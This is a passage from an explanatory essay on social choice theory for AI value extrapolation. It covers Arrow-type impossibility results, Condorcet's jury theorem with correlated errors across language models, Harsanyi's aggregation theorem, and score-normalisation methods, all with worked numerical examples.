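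Sana and colleagues also measured how badly rules violate the conditions in practice, using 1,070 Scottish local elections. They removed one candidate at a time and checked how far the order of the others changed. A rule's first score is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it always reverses. Its second score falls when the result contradicts a large majority on some pair of candidates. Of the five rules they compared, Borda most often scored highest on both measures. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, Borda scored 0.93 and 1.00, against 0.80 and 0.44 for plurality. The 0.44 means that plurality ranked two candidates in an order that only about 31 percent of voters shared.

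Borda's violations of independence may therefore often be mild. But removing candidates from real elections does not show what happens when someone adds options to change the winner, as an AI's designers could.

### When disagreement has a simple shape

Majority voting meets the remaining conditions if the rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the options can be arranged on one line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the farther they are from it in either direction. Preferences over tax rates are often single-peaked. The political economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with such rankings, majorities cannot form a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins.

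The original laboratory rankings fit the line A, B, C, which runs from people now alive to people living centuries from now. Starting from the A end, group 1 makes up 45 percent of the runs and group 3 brings the total to 65 percent, so the median run is in group 3 and B wins. The cycle appeared when group 2's ranking changed to put B last, with C still first. Every option was then last in some group's ranking, which cannot happen when all the rankings fit such a line.

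Some political scientists think discussion leads people to see an issue along one shared dimension, and polls of people before and after organised deliberation are consistent with this. Extrapolation might similarly produce single-peaked endpoints, but it can also do the opposite, as when a new belief about longer lives stopped Group 2 from fitting the line. Possible goals for an AI also differ in many more ways than tax rates do.

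Cycles may be rare even when rankings aren't single-peaked. With many runs, they would be common if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much less likely. Runs that start from the same person will probably depart from it a good deal. That makes majority voting more promising, but designers would still need another rule for the cases where it fails.

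### Settling for less than a ranking

A rule could rank one option above another when every run does, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. In the laboratory, this would leave all three programmes unranked, because the runs do not all agree on any pair.

Treating such pairs as ties does not help much. In 1969 Allan Gibbard proved that if "strictly better" must be transitive but "tied" need not be, any rule that meets Arrow's conditions apart from the ban on dictators creates an oligarchy. This group gets its way when its members agree, and each member can veto a strict preference against its own. If all 100 runs belonged to the oligarchy, one run that ended in madness could stop the combined result from favouring anything the other 99 preferred. The laboratory needs only a winner, but Hedden and Nebel point out that impossibility theorems also exist for rules that pick winners without ranking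 the rest.

Another way to relax the conditions is to use a lottery, in which the AI draws one run at random and adopts its ranking. This meets the Pareto condition, and the chance that A ends up above B depends only on how the runs rank those two. The drawn run is a dictator, but no run is certain to be drawn.

The maximal lottery always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so adding D would not stop it from choosing B. In the laboratory's cycle, however, its result still depends on the list of options. Without B, C would win for certain instead of with 60 percent probability. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) notes that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method for language models, has the same solution. A random result may be acceptable when an AI answers a question, but it is harder to defend for a choice that everyone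 has to live with.

### Why scores on separate scales do not help

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that replacing them with scores doesn't avoid the impossibility if each endpoint has its own scale.

When each group's scores are on a separate scale, only the relative sizes of the gaps between them have meaning. In the close-second version, group 1 gives A, B and C scores of 10, 6 and 0. Multiplying these by 2.25 and subtracting 12.5 gives 10, 1 and −12.5, which express the same values. But the scores for A and B are now the same as in the distant-second version. Independence requires the rule to ignore C when it orders A and B, so it cannot distinguish a close second from a distant one. It can use only the fact that A is higher, which is already in the ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

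Rules that meet all of Arrow's conditions become possible once endpoints share some part of a scale:

- If we can compare levels of score, we can choose the option whose lowest score is highest. This rule is called maximin.
- If we can compare gaps between scores, we can add the scores up.
- If the endpoints share only a zero point, such as the result of doing nothing, we can count how many of them place each option below it.

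If the laboratory scores were on a common scale, maximin would choose B in the distant-second version, because B's lowest score is 1 while A and C each have a lowest score of 0. The weighted sum would choose A, which gets 4.5, against 3.9 for C and 2.8 for B. A common scale therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility result but doesn't determine which rule to use.

### When some endpoints have only rankings

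Some runs may end in a ranking like Kant's and others in a view that provides scores. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that covers this mixture, and they mention uncertainty between moral theories as a case where it may apply. Sort the endpoints into groups by type of scale, with no way to compare one group with another. Khmelnitskaya keeps Arrow's conditions on domain, ordering, Pareto and independence, and adds three more:

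- If every endpoint gives two options equal scores, the options tie.
- Tiny changes in scores cannot overturn a strict preference.
- Rescaling a group's scores in a way its type of scale permits does not affect the result.

One group of endpoints then determines the entire combined ranking, and the others do not even break ties.

Without the condition on tiny changes, the AI could rank the endpoints by priority, following the one with the highest weight and consulting the next only in a tie. Hedden and Nebel consider such priorities too extreme for most purposes, because the smallest loss by one standard can outweigh any gain by the others.

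Hedden and Nebel prefer to reject the condition on rescaling. If every number in a list of lengths doubles, either the objects have become twice as long or someone has switched from inches to half-inches. A rule should ignore a change of units, but it need not ignore a change in the objects. Khmelnitskaya's conditions apply only to the numbers, which are the same in both cases. Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with the quantities themselves, which makes many rules possible. One fixes a unit for each standard and adds up the results. They offer it as proof that a rule can exist rather than as a recommendation, and they think the same reply works against Arrow.

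The reply is less helpful for extrapolation. Hedden and Nebel acknowledge that someone might defend the condition by arguing that nobody could tell the two kinds of change apart. An AI could easily face that problem, because it would have to know whether one endpoint involves twice as much concern as another or merely uses larger numbers. If the runs don't show which, the designers have to set the units themselves.

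### Is it impossible to align AI with many people?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) concludes from results of this kind that, in Sana and colleagues' summary, no voting rule can combine diverse preferences fairly and consistently without violating essential principles, including individual rights.

Sen's "liberal paradox" shows how rights can conflict with the Pareto condition. Two men, Prude and Lewd, must decide who, if anyone, reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition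 ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, and the combined ranking is a cycle.

These theorems don't show that alignment with many people is impossible. Arrow showed that no rule based on rankings meets all five conditions for every combination of rankings, but a rule can still treat everyone acceptably on the rankings that people actually have. It is also unclear whether fairness requires independence, and Sana and colleagues deliberately avoid saying that it does. Sen's paradox depends on people having preferences about each other's private lives, and they might give up some of those preferences on reflection.

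Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic, as suggested by the title of their position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites it among works that treat the question of which axioms a reward model satisfies as central. Asking that question is the better way to use Arrow's theorem. The theorem shows designers that they must give up at least one of its conditions, and they can then compare the effects of giving up each one. But two reasonable designers could still choose differently.

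### Which conditions can a reward model meet?

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule can produce any ranking, which many reward models cannot do. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a response by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. If the only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 for three responses, the model can rank them in ascending or descending order. It cannot produce the other four rankings, even if all annotators agree on one.

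Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Earlier work by Ge and colleagues (2024) had shown that a linear reward model can violate the Pareto condition after ordinary training. Hollender and Kraiczy explain why with a case that needs only one principle and three responses. Here is a version with specific numbers, in which the principle scores a response with features *x* and *y* as 0.1*x* + *y*:

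| Response | *x* | *y* | Score under the principle | Score from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The size of the model's coefficients is limited. Response *a* differs far more from *b* and *c* than *b* and *c* differ from each other, so the model reduces its training error most by scoring *a* highly, which it does by putting nearly all the weight on *x*. It therefore ranks *b* above *c*, contrary to the only principle involved. Disagreement between several principles can limit the coefficients in a similar way.

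Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models can still violate the condition, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited coefficients. A linear model meets the Pareto condition if its training comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly and the two responses are the same distance apart in every comparison. It can still contradict the majority ranking, even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. Real data will rarely be this regular, so the result is more useful as a guide to collecting comparisons than as a guarantee.

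Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each response's score. They compute the smallest corrections that satisfy the Pareto condition and respect majority preferences when those contain no cycle. This works for any set of rankings, but only for responses already in the data, since a new response has no correction. They therefore developed a second method, which also reduces the violations that remain when the model runs without corrections. On one set of real annotators' judgments, it produced 16.12 percent fewer violations than a standard linear model.

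A linear reward model trained on comparisons from extrapolation runs could rank one option above another even when every run preferred the second. This would violate the Pareto condition, even though nobody had chosen to give it up.

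## When is a majority of runs evidence of the right answer?

Arrow's conditions apply to rules for reconciling preferences. If endpoints are instead fallible measurements of one right answer, a majority of them may be evidence of which answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a single run is right and whether the runs' errors are correlated.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

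In 1785 Condorcet published a theorem about juries that applies here. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and an odd number *n* of runs vote on it. Each run is right with probability *p*. The runs are also independent: whichever answer is right, learning that one run got it right doesn't change the chance that another did. Then

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

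Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, so each term is the chance that exactly *k* runs are right. With three runs and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

If *p* is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as *n* grows. With 101 runs and *p* = 0.6, it is about 98 percent. On average 60.6 runs are right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only if the number of right runs falls about two standard deviations or more below average.

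If *p* is below one half, adding runs makes the majority less likely to be right. When each run is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 runs is right only about 2 percent of the time. This could happen in extrapolation if a bad argument persuades most of the minds that hear it. More runs would then make the wrong result look more certain.

The threshold of one half applies to questions with two answers. With more answers, the right one only has to be more common than each wrong one, so runs that are right 40 percent of the time can still pick the right winner if their errors are spread over several wrong answers. Adding less accurate runs can also make the result worse. If a run that is right 90 percent of the time is combined with two that are right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time.

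Under Condorcet's assumptions, a majority with a larger lead is also more likely to be right. If each voter is right with probability *p* and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power of its lead in votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent when the vote is 8 to 6.

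In the original laboratory example, B beats A by 55 runs to 45. Suppose one of the two programmes is better by the standard the runs are meant to measure, and each run identifies it with probability 0.6. The odds in favour of B are then 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. A modest lead produces such high odds only because the calculation treats the runs as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

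### Runs that err together

To see what happens without independence, count a run as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each of these numbers has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum has *n* terms of size *v*, one for each run, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *rv*, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average vote:

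Var(average) = (*v* / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3, 101 runs count as 101 / 31, or about 3.3 independent votes. A million runs would also count as about 3.3, because *m* can never exceed 1 / *r*. The share of correct runs still averages 60 percent, but it typically differs from that average by 27 percentage points instead of 5, so it often falls below half.

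The effective number measures how much the average vote varies. How often the majority is right also depends on how the errors coincide. Suppose that on 30 percent of questions all the runs repeat a single verdict, and on the rest they vote independently. Then *r* is 0.3, yet a majority of 101 runs is right about 87 percent of the time.

A less favourable pattern arises when some shared influence affects every vote on every question. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a standard model of this. Each voter has a hidden score made up of a common factor and an individual part, both drawn from a normal distribution, and votes correctly if the score is on the right side of a cutoff. The latent correlation ρ is the share of the score's variance that comes from the common factor. As the number of voters grows without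 limit, the majority's chance of being right approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For *p* = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, this is Φ(0.253 / 0.548) = Φ(0.463), or about 68 percent. Infinitely many voters therefore add only 8 percentage points to the accuracy of one.

Votes are less correlated than the scores behind them, because a vote shows only which side of the cutoff a score is on. At this accuracy, the example's latent correlation of 0.3 between scores produces a correlation of only about 0.19 between votes. For votes to correlate at 0.3, the latent correlation has to be about 0.46, which lowers the ceiling to about 65 percent.

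Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that, in this model, no method of combining the votes has a higher limit than majority voting. With a latent correlation of 0.3, the laboratory's 55 to 45 vote for B makes it about 54 percent likely that B is better, rather than 98 percent.

### Why extrapolation runs would share errors

Runs can be correlated even if no run influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against confusing correlation with influence. Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but voters who heard the same witness may still all make the same mistake. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, say this is arguably the situation in every courtroom.

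Extrapolation runs for one person would all use the same record of that person. Suppose Fred's surviving letters are mostly to his devout mother, and they make him sound more religious than he is. Every run then starts from a Fred who is too religious, whatever order the arguments come in. The runs would also use the same AI to predict how he would change. If it underestimates how much grief changes people, it will do so in every run. The runs would also share a standard for judging arguments. If the AI gives too much weight to simple general principles, it will tend to lead both the twenty-year-old and the fifty-year-old Fred towards one. Varying the starting time and the order of the arguments helps to average out the effects of those two choices, but does not remove these shared errors.

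One might hope to restore the jury theorem by treating the shared record as given. Once we fix the record, the remaining differences between runs may well be independent. But then the other assumption fails, because with a misleading record each run may be wrong more often than right. Suppose the record is good with probability 0.75, in which case each run is right 70 percent of the time, and otherwise misleading, in which case each run is right 30 percent of the time. A single run is still right 60 percent of the time overall. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a majority is right:

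| Number of runs | Independent runs, each right 60% of the time | Independent runs, each right 40% of the time | Runs that share a record, which may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 65 | 35 | 64 |
| 11 | 75 | 25 | 71 |
| 101 | 98 | 2 | 75 |

In the last column, the majority is right at most 75 percent of the time, which is the chance that the record is good. With a misleading record, the majority of 101 runs is almost always wrong, whereas a single run would be right 30 percent of the time. The AI can't tell from the vote count which kind of record it has, because the runs split about 70 to 30 either way. If it treated the runs as independent and each 60 percent likely to be right, it would put the odds that a majority of 71 to 30 is right at more than 16 million to one, when they are actually 3 to 1.

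### How often language models make the same mistakes

Nobody can measure the correlation between extrapolation runs yet, but researchers have measured it between language models, which an early extrapolation procedure might well use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer, averaged across pairs, 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent and 13 percent.

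Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. So better models may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same wrong answer, while on others their answers were spread about as widely as random guesses.

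*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number of votes to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored 1,000 of these judgments against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent in a simulation where they kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

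Choosing models from different developers did not solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69 percent. This is discouraging for extrapolation, which consists largely of reasoning, but it is only one result on one kind of task. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, though the comparison favours people because the answer key is the majority of their own answers.

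These nine models differ from each other more than repeated runs of one procedure probably would. Li and Hai came closer to testing repeated runs when they had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item once with its randomness turned off and three times with it turned on, giving 174,384 votes. The latent correlation between repeated votes by the same model averaged 0.84, with a median of 1.00. It averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. If runs that were each right 60 percent of the time had a latent correlation of 0.84, the majority of infinitely many runs would be right only 61 percent of the time.

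Extrapolation runs would probably vary more than this, because they would also differ in their starting times and the order of arguments. Repetition can also help more than Li and Hai's figures suggest. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small models averaged 48.6 percent on mathematics and general knowledge when they reasoned through each question once, and 53.2 percent when they did so several times and the most common answer won. This is probably because slips in a calculation lead to many different wrong answers, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one. But the method fails when a shared mistake makes one wrong answer more common than the right one.

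*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) found that such shared mistakes were common among 15 models given 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models had not received, or on a court ruling from after their training. An incomplete record of a person could mislead extrapolation runs in the same way.

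Voting is still useful. Identifying the best model takes an answer key, and someone without one would do better to compare the majority with a model picked at random. The 15 models averaged about 75 percent on the Colombian questions, and Kohli's nine judges averaged about 68 percent on theirs. The majority beat the average in both cases, but it was much less reliable than you would expect from the number of votes.

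### Value questions have no answer key

All of these studies could measure shared errors because they had a list of right answers. No such list exists for questions of value, so designers would see only how often runs agree. If 95 of 100 runs agree, they may all be close to the truth or have made the same mistake. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will disagree with the rest in about 61 percent of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right.

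The closest studies to value questions use human judgments as a substitute for an answer key. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted various openings, and compared 450 of these ratings with ratings they made themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. When Kohli's nine judges had to pick the better of two responses to a request, they were worth 2.0 independent votes. Shared errors are therefore not limited to questions of fact. But a model that departs from a human rating is not necessarily wrong, and none of these models had to work out what a person would value after decades of reflection. The studies give a reason to expect correlated errors in value extrapolation, but not an estimate of how strong the correlation would be.

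Designers could look for shared errors by changing what the runs have in common. They could use a different AI, give it a different part of the person's record, or have people with other ideas of good reasoning select the arguments. If the results changed, the earlier agreement depended partly on whatever was replaced. Unchanged results should raise confidence only somewhat, because the runs might still share an error from something nobody thought to vary. Designers could also use a person's record only up to age thirty and compare the prediction with what she valued at fifty. This would test predictions of how she actually changed, not of how she would have changed with more knowledge and better reasoning.

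### If there is nothing to be right about

All versions of the jury theorem assume a right answer that does not depend on the vote. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls this the "main metaphysical assumption". The right answer need not be a moral truth that holds for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can rest on a standard that people constructed, provided they constructed it before the vote. So if ideally extrapolating Fred's values would always give the same result, that result is a fact about him, and imperfect runs can be right or wrong about it.

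But even the ideal extrapolation might end in different values depending on which argument Fred heard first. If his values on reflection simply are the various endpoints, as on the claims reading, then a majority of them isn't evidence of any further fact. With two options, there is still reason to follow the majority, because doing so leaves the fewest endpoints on the losing side. But that argument assumes every endpoint has the same amount at stake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if the stakes differ, the total benefit is greatest when each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose.

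More runs would still be useful, but only for measuring how often the procedure leads to each endpoint. They would not change that frequency. If an endpoint's true share is 60 percent, 100 independent runs will typically estimate it to within about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 runs to within half a point.

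## How can scores from different endpoints be put on one scale?

Knowing exactly how often extrapolation leads to each endpoint would not tell the designers how much each endpoint has at stake, but scores can help with this. The simplest rule multiplies each endpoint's score for an option by the endpoint's weight and adds up the results. In the literature on moral uncertainty, this sum is called the option's "expected choiceworthiness". MacAskill and colleagues defend choosing the option with the highest sum as the default, except where no such sum exists.

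With the laboratory's scores as they stand, the totals are:

| Option | Close-second version | Distant-second version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 |
| B | 0.80 × 6 + 0.20 × 10 = 6.8 | 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.8 |
| C | 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.9 | 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 3.9 |

Summing the scores selects B in the first version and A in the second, but it assumes that a point is worth the same at every endpoint.

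### Why two endpoints may have no common unit

Multiplying group 1's scores in the close-second version by 3 gives 30, 18 and 0. These numbers express the same values as before, but A's total is now 13.5 and B's is 12.2, so A wins. Any multiplier above about 2.3 has this effect. Adding a constant to all of group 1's scores would not change the winner, because it would change every option's total by the same amount. The designers therefore need to set only the size of each endpoint's unit.

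Some values seem to have no common unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, and total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. Halving average well-being to quadruple the population is wrong on the first view, and not doing so is wrong on the second. We can't tell from either view which wrong is greater.

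One way to set a common unit is to match two views in a case where they agree, but the result depends on which case we choose. Average and total utilitarianism agree in a world with one person, because average and total well-being are then the same number, so it seems natural to score a unit of her well-being equally on both views. But in a world of 8 billion people, raising everyone's well-being by one unit then scores 1 on the average view and 8 billion on the total view. Total utilitarianism would settle almost every real decision, even for someone who thought average utilitarianism much more likely to be true. If we instead matched the views in worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism would settle almost everything.

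Endpoints extrapolated from the same person may have more in common, but they can raise the same problem. Suppose one version of Fred thinks a friend's death is a thousand times worse than a day of toothache, and another thinks it is ten thousand times worse. If we match their scores for the toothache, the second version cares ten times as much about the death as the first, but if we match their scores for the death, the second cares a tenth as much about the toothache.

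### What Harsanyi proved

The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that supports adding scores. It has three conditions, which for endpoints are:

- Each endpoint ranks gambles by expected utility. It gives every outcome a number, and the value of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
- The combined result also ranks gambles by expected utility.
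- If every endpoint considers one gamble at least as good as another, so does the combined result. If some endpoint also considers it better, the combined result ranks it higher.

The third condition is a version of the Pareto condition for gambles. Harsanyi proved that under these conditions, the combined score must be a weighted sum of the endpoints' scores.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof using two people and fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann scores an apple at *a*, and Bob scores a strawberry at *s*. The combined scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. On that scale, *w* is the score when Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut, and *v* is the score when Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets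 a banana.

1. For Ann, an apple is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *a* of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the Pareto condition requires the combined result to treat the two as equally good. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore scores *aw*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann scores *sv*.
2. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good overall.
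3. Let *x* be the score when Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. The first toss is worth *x*/2 and the second (*aw* + *sv*)/2, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

The theorem doesn't determine the multipliers *w* and *v*. They must add up to 1, since *x* is 1 when both people get bananas, but *w* could be 0.5 or 0.99. Tripling Ann's multiplier has the same effect as tripling all her scores, so choosing the multipliers and choosing the units are the same problem. In the close-second version, B wins with multipliers of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, but tripling the first to 1.35 makes A win, and Harsanyi's conditions permit both sets.

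The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to extrapolated volition. It argues that an AI may make a choice that is worse for everyone unless it maximises a weighted sum. In an example from the comments, one endpoint scores three options 0, 1 and 4, and another scores them 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between the first two options or between the last two. If it uses maximin, it chooses the middle option in either case, so each endpoint's expected score is 1. If it adds the scores, it chooses the first option in one case and the third in the other, so each endpoint's expected score is 2.

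Another comment concedes that there is no objective way to define an unbiased scale. The post also uses a weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone prefers the same option. That condition allows multipliers of zero, so even an AI that follows only one endpoint would satisfy it.

One can also reject the second of Harsanyi's conditions. If six people want a slice of pie that nobody can divide, rolling a die seems fairer than giving it to one of them. But a ranking by expected utility never places a gamble above all of its possible outcomes. This objection is serious if endpoints are claimants, who might each deserve a chance, but much weaker if they are evidence about what is best.

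### Multipliers that change with the option

In Harsanyi's theorem, each endpoint's multiplier stays the same for every option. Designers might want to vary it between options, for example to give an endpoint less weight where its scores depend on an unreliable forecast. Szabo and Modgil (2025) prove in *Accounting for Context* that this can violate the Pareto condition.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, which can save either the insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The country is under blockade, so many diabetics may die without the insulin. The robot is uncertain between two theories. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism follows a rule where it has one and otherwise considers the consequences. Both theories favour the left room:

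| Theory | Score, left room | Weight, left room | Score, right room | Weight, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The theories start with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil divide a theory's weight by ten wherever it relies on the robot's forecasts, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories rely on forecasts, so rescaling restores the original weights. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism uses a rule about saving lives instead, so only act utilitarianism loses weight. The robot goes right, although both theories favour going left.

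Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox rather than a flaw. At the University of California, Berkeley, individual departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted them at a lower rate because more women applied to the selective departments. A commenter on the LessWrong post objects to a similar reversal. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and one for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. If Alice's view counts double on breast cancer and Bob's counts double on prostate cancer, the prostate cure wins by 210 to 180, even though both prefer the breast cancer cure. The commenter considers this a good reason not to build an AI that way.

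The commenter's conclusion is more convincing, because the robot's decision depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores gives 4 and 3, which represent the same values as 1 and 0. The weighted sums then become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right, so the robot goes left. When multipliers vary between options, the endpoints need a common zero as well as a common unit. The robot could instead include its doubts in the scores by lowering its estimate of how many people the insulin would save. If the right room then scored higher under both theories, going there would not violate the Pareto condition.

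### Taking the unit from the scores themselves

If endpoints share no unit, designers can create one by choosing a statistic, such as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and rescaling each endpoint's scores to make it equal for all of them. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in 2000, the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". In each situation, it treats the best available options of all theories as equally right, and likewise their worst available options. In general, range normalisation replaces an endpoint's score *s*(*o*) for option *o* with

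(*s*(*o*) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Range normalisation rescales each endpoint's scores so that its best option scores 1 and its worst 0. The laboratory's scores already have equal ranges, so this divides the earlier totals by 10, and B still wins in the close-second version and A in the distant-second version.

Variance normalisation sets the spread of all the scores equal, not just the distance between the extremes. If *m* is the mean of an endpoint's scores for *n* options, the new score is

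(*s*(*o*) − *m*) / σ, where σ² = (1/*n*) × Σ (*s*(*o*) − *m*)²

Subtracting the mean does not affect which option wins, so we can just divide each group's scores by their standard deviation, σ. In the close-second version, σ is 4.11 for groups 1 and 2 and 4.32 for group 3. B wins with a total of 1.63, ahead of A with 1.09 and C with 0.94. In the distant-second version, A wins with 1.00, ahead of C with 0.87 and B with 0.64. Both methods therefore choose the same programmes.

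Other statistics that could be set equal include:

- the highest score minus the mean (max-mean)
- the mean minus the lowest score (mean-min)
- the average distance of the scores from their median (mean absolute deviation)
- the average gap between the scores of two options (mean absolute difference)

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned the first of these, and Amartya Sen mentioned a version of the second. Each did so to argue that equalising the range is arbitrary. If every endpoint gives all the options the same score, no method needs to rescale the scores.

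### The argument for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare these methods by a "principle of equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They first reject max-mean and mean-min because these treat mirror-image theories differently. Suppose one endpoint scores nine options 1 and a tenth 0, while another scores nine options 0 and the tenth 1. The highest score is 0.1 above the mean at the first endpoint and 0.9 above it at the second. Max-mean rescales the scores to make these distances equal, so the gap between the best and worst options becomes nine times as large at the first endpoint as at the second. Mean-min instead makes the gap nine times as large at the second endpoint.

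Range normalisation treats mirror images alike, but it ignores how the scores are distributed between the extremes. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent credence in a view that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. With equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist view as the entire distance between the utilitarian extremes. Her family's lives are only a tiny part of that distance, so 1 percent credence in the absolutist view is enough to make lying the worse option.

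Variance normalisation would give the absolutist view less influence. Suppose one endpoint scores half the options 0 and half 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Another scores 1 percent of the options 0, 1 percent 1 and the rest 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07. Equalising the standard deviations enlarges the second endpoint's gaps about sevenfold relative to the first's. Whether this would be enough for Sophie depends on how rare the extreme outcomes are among the options.

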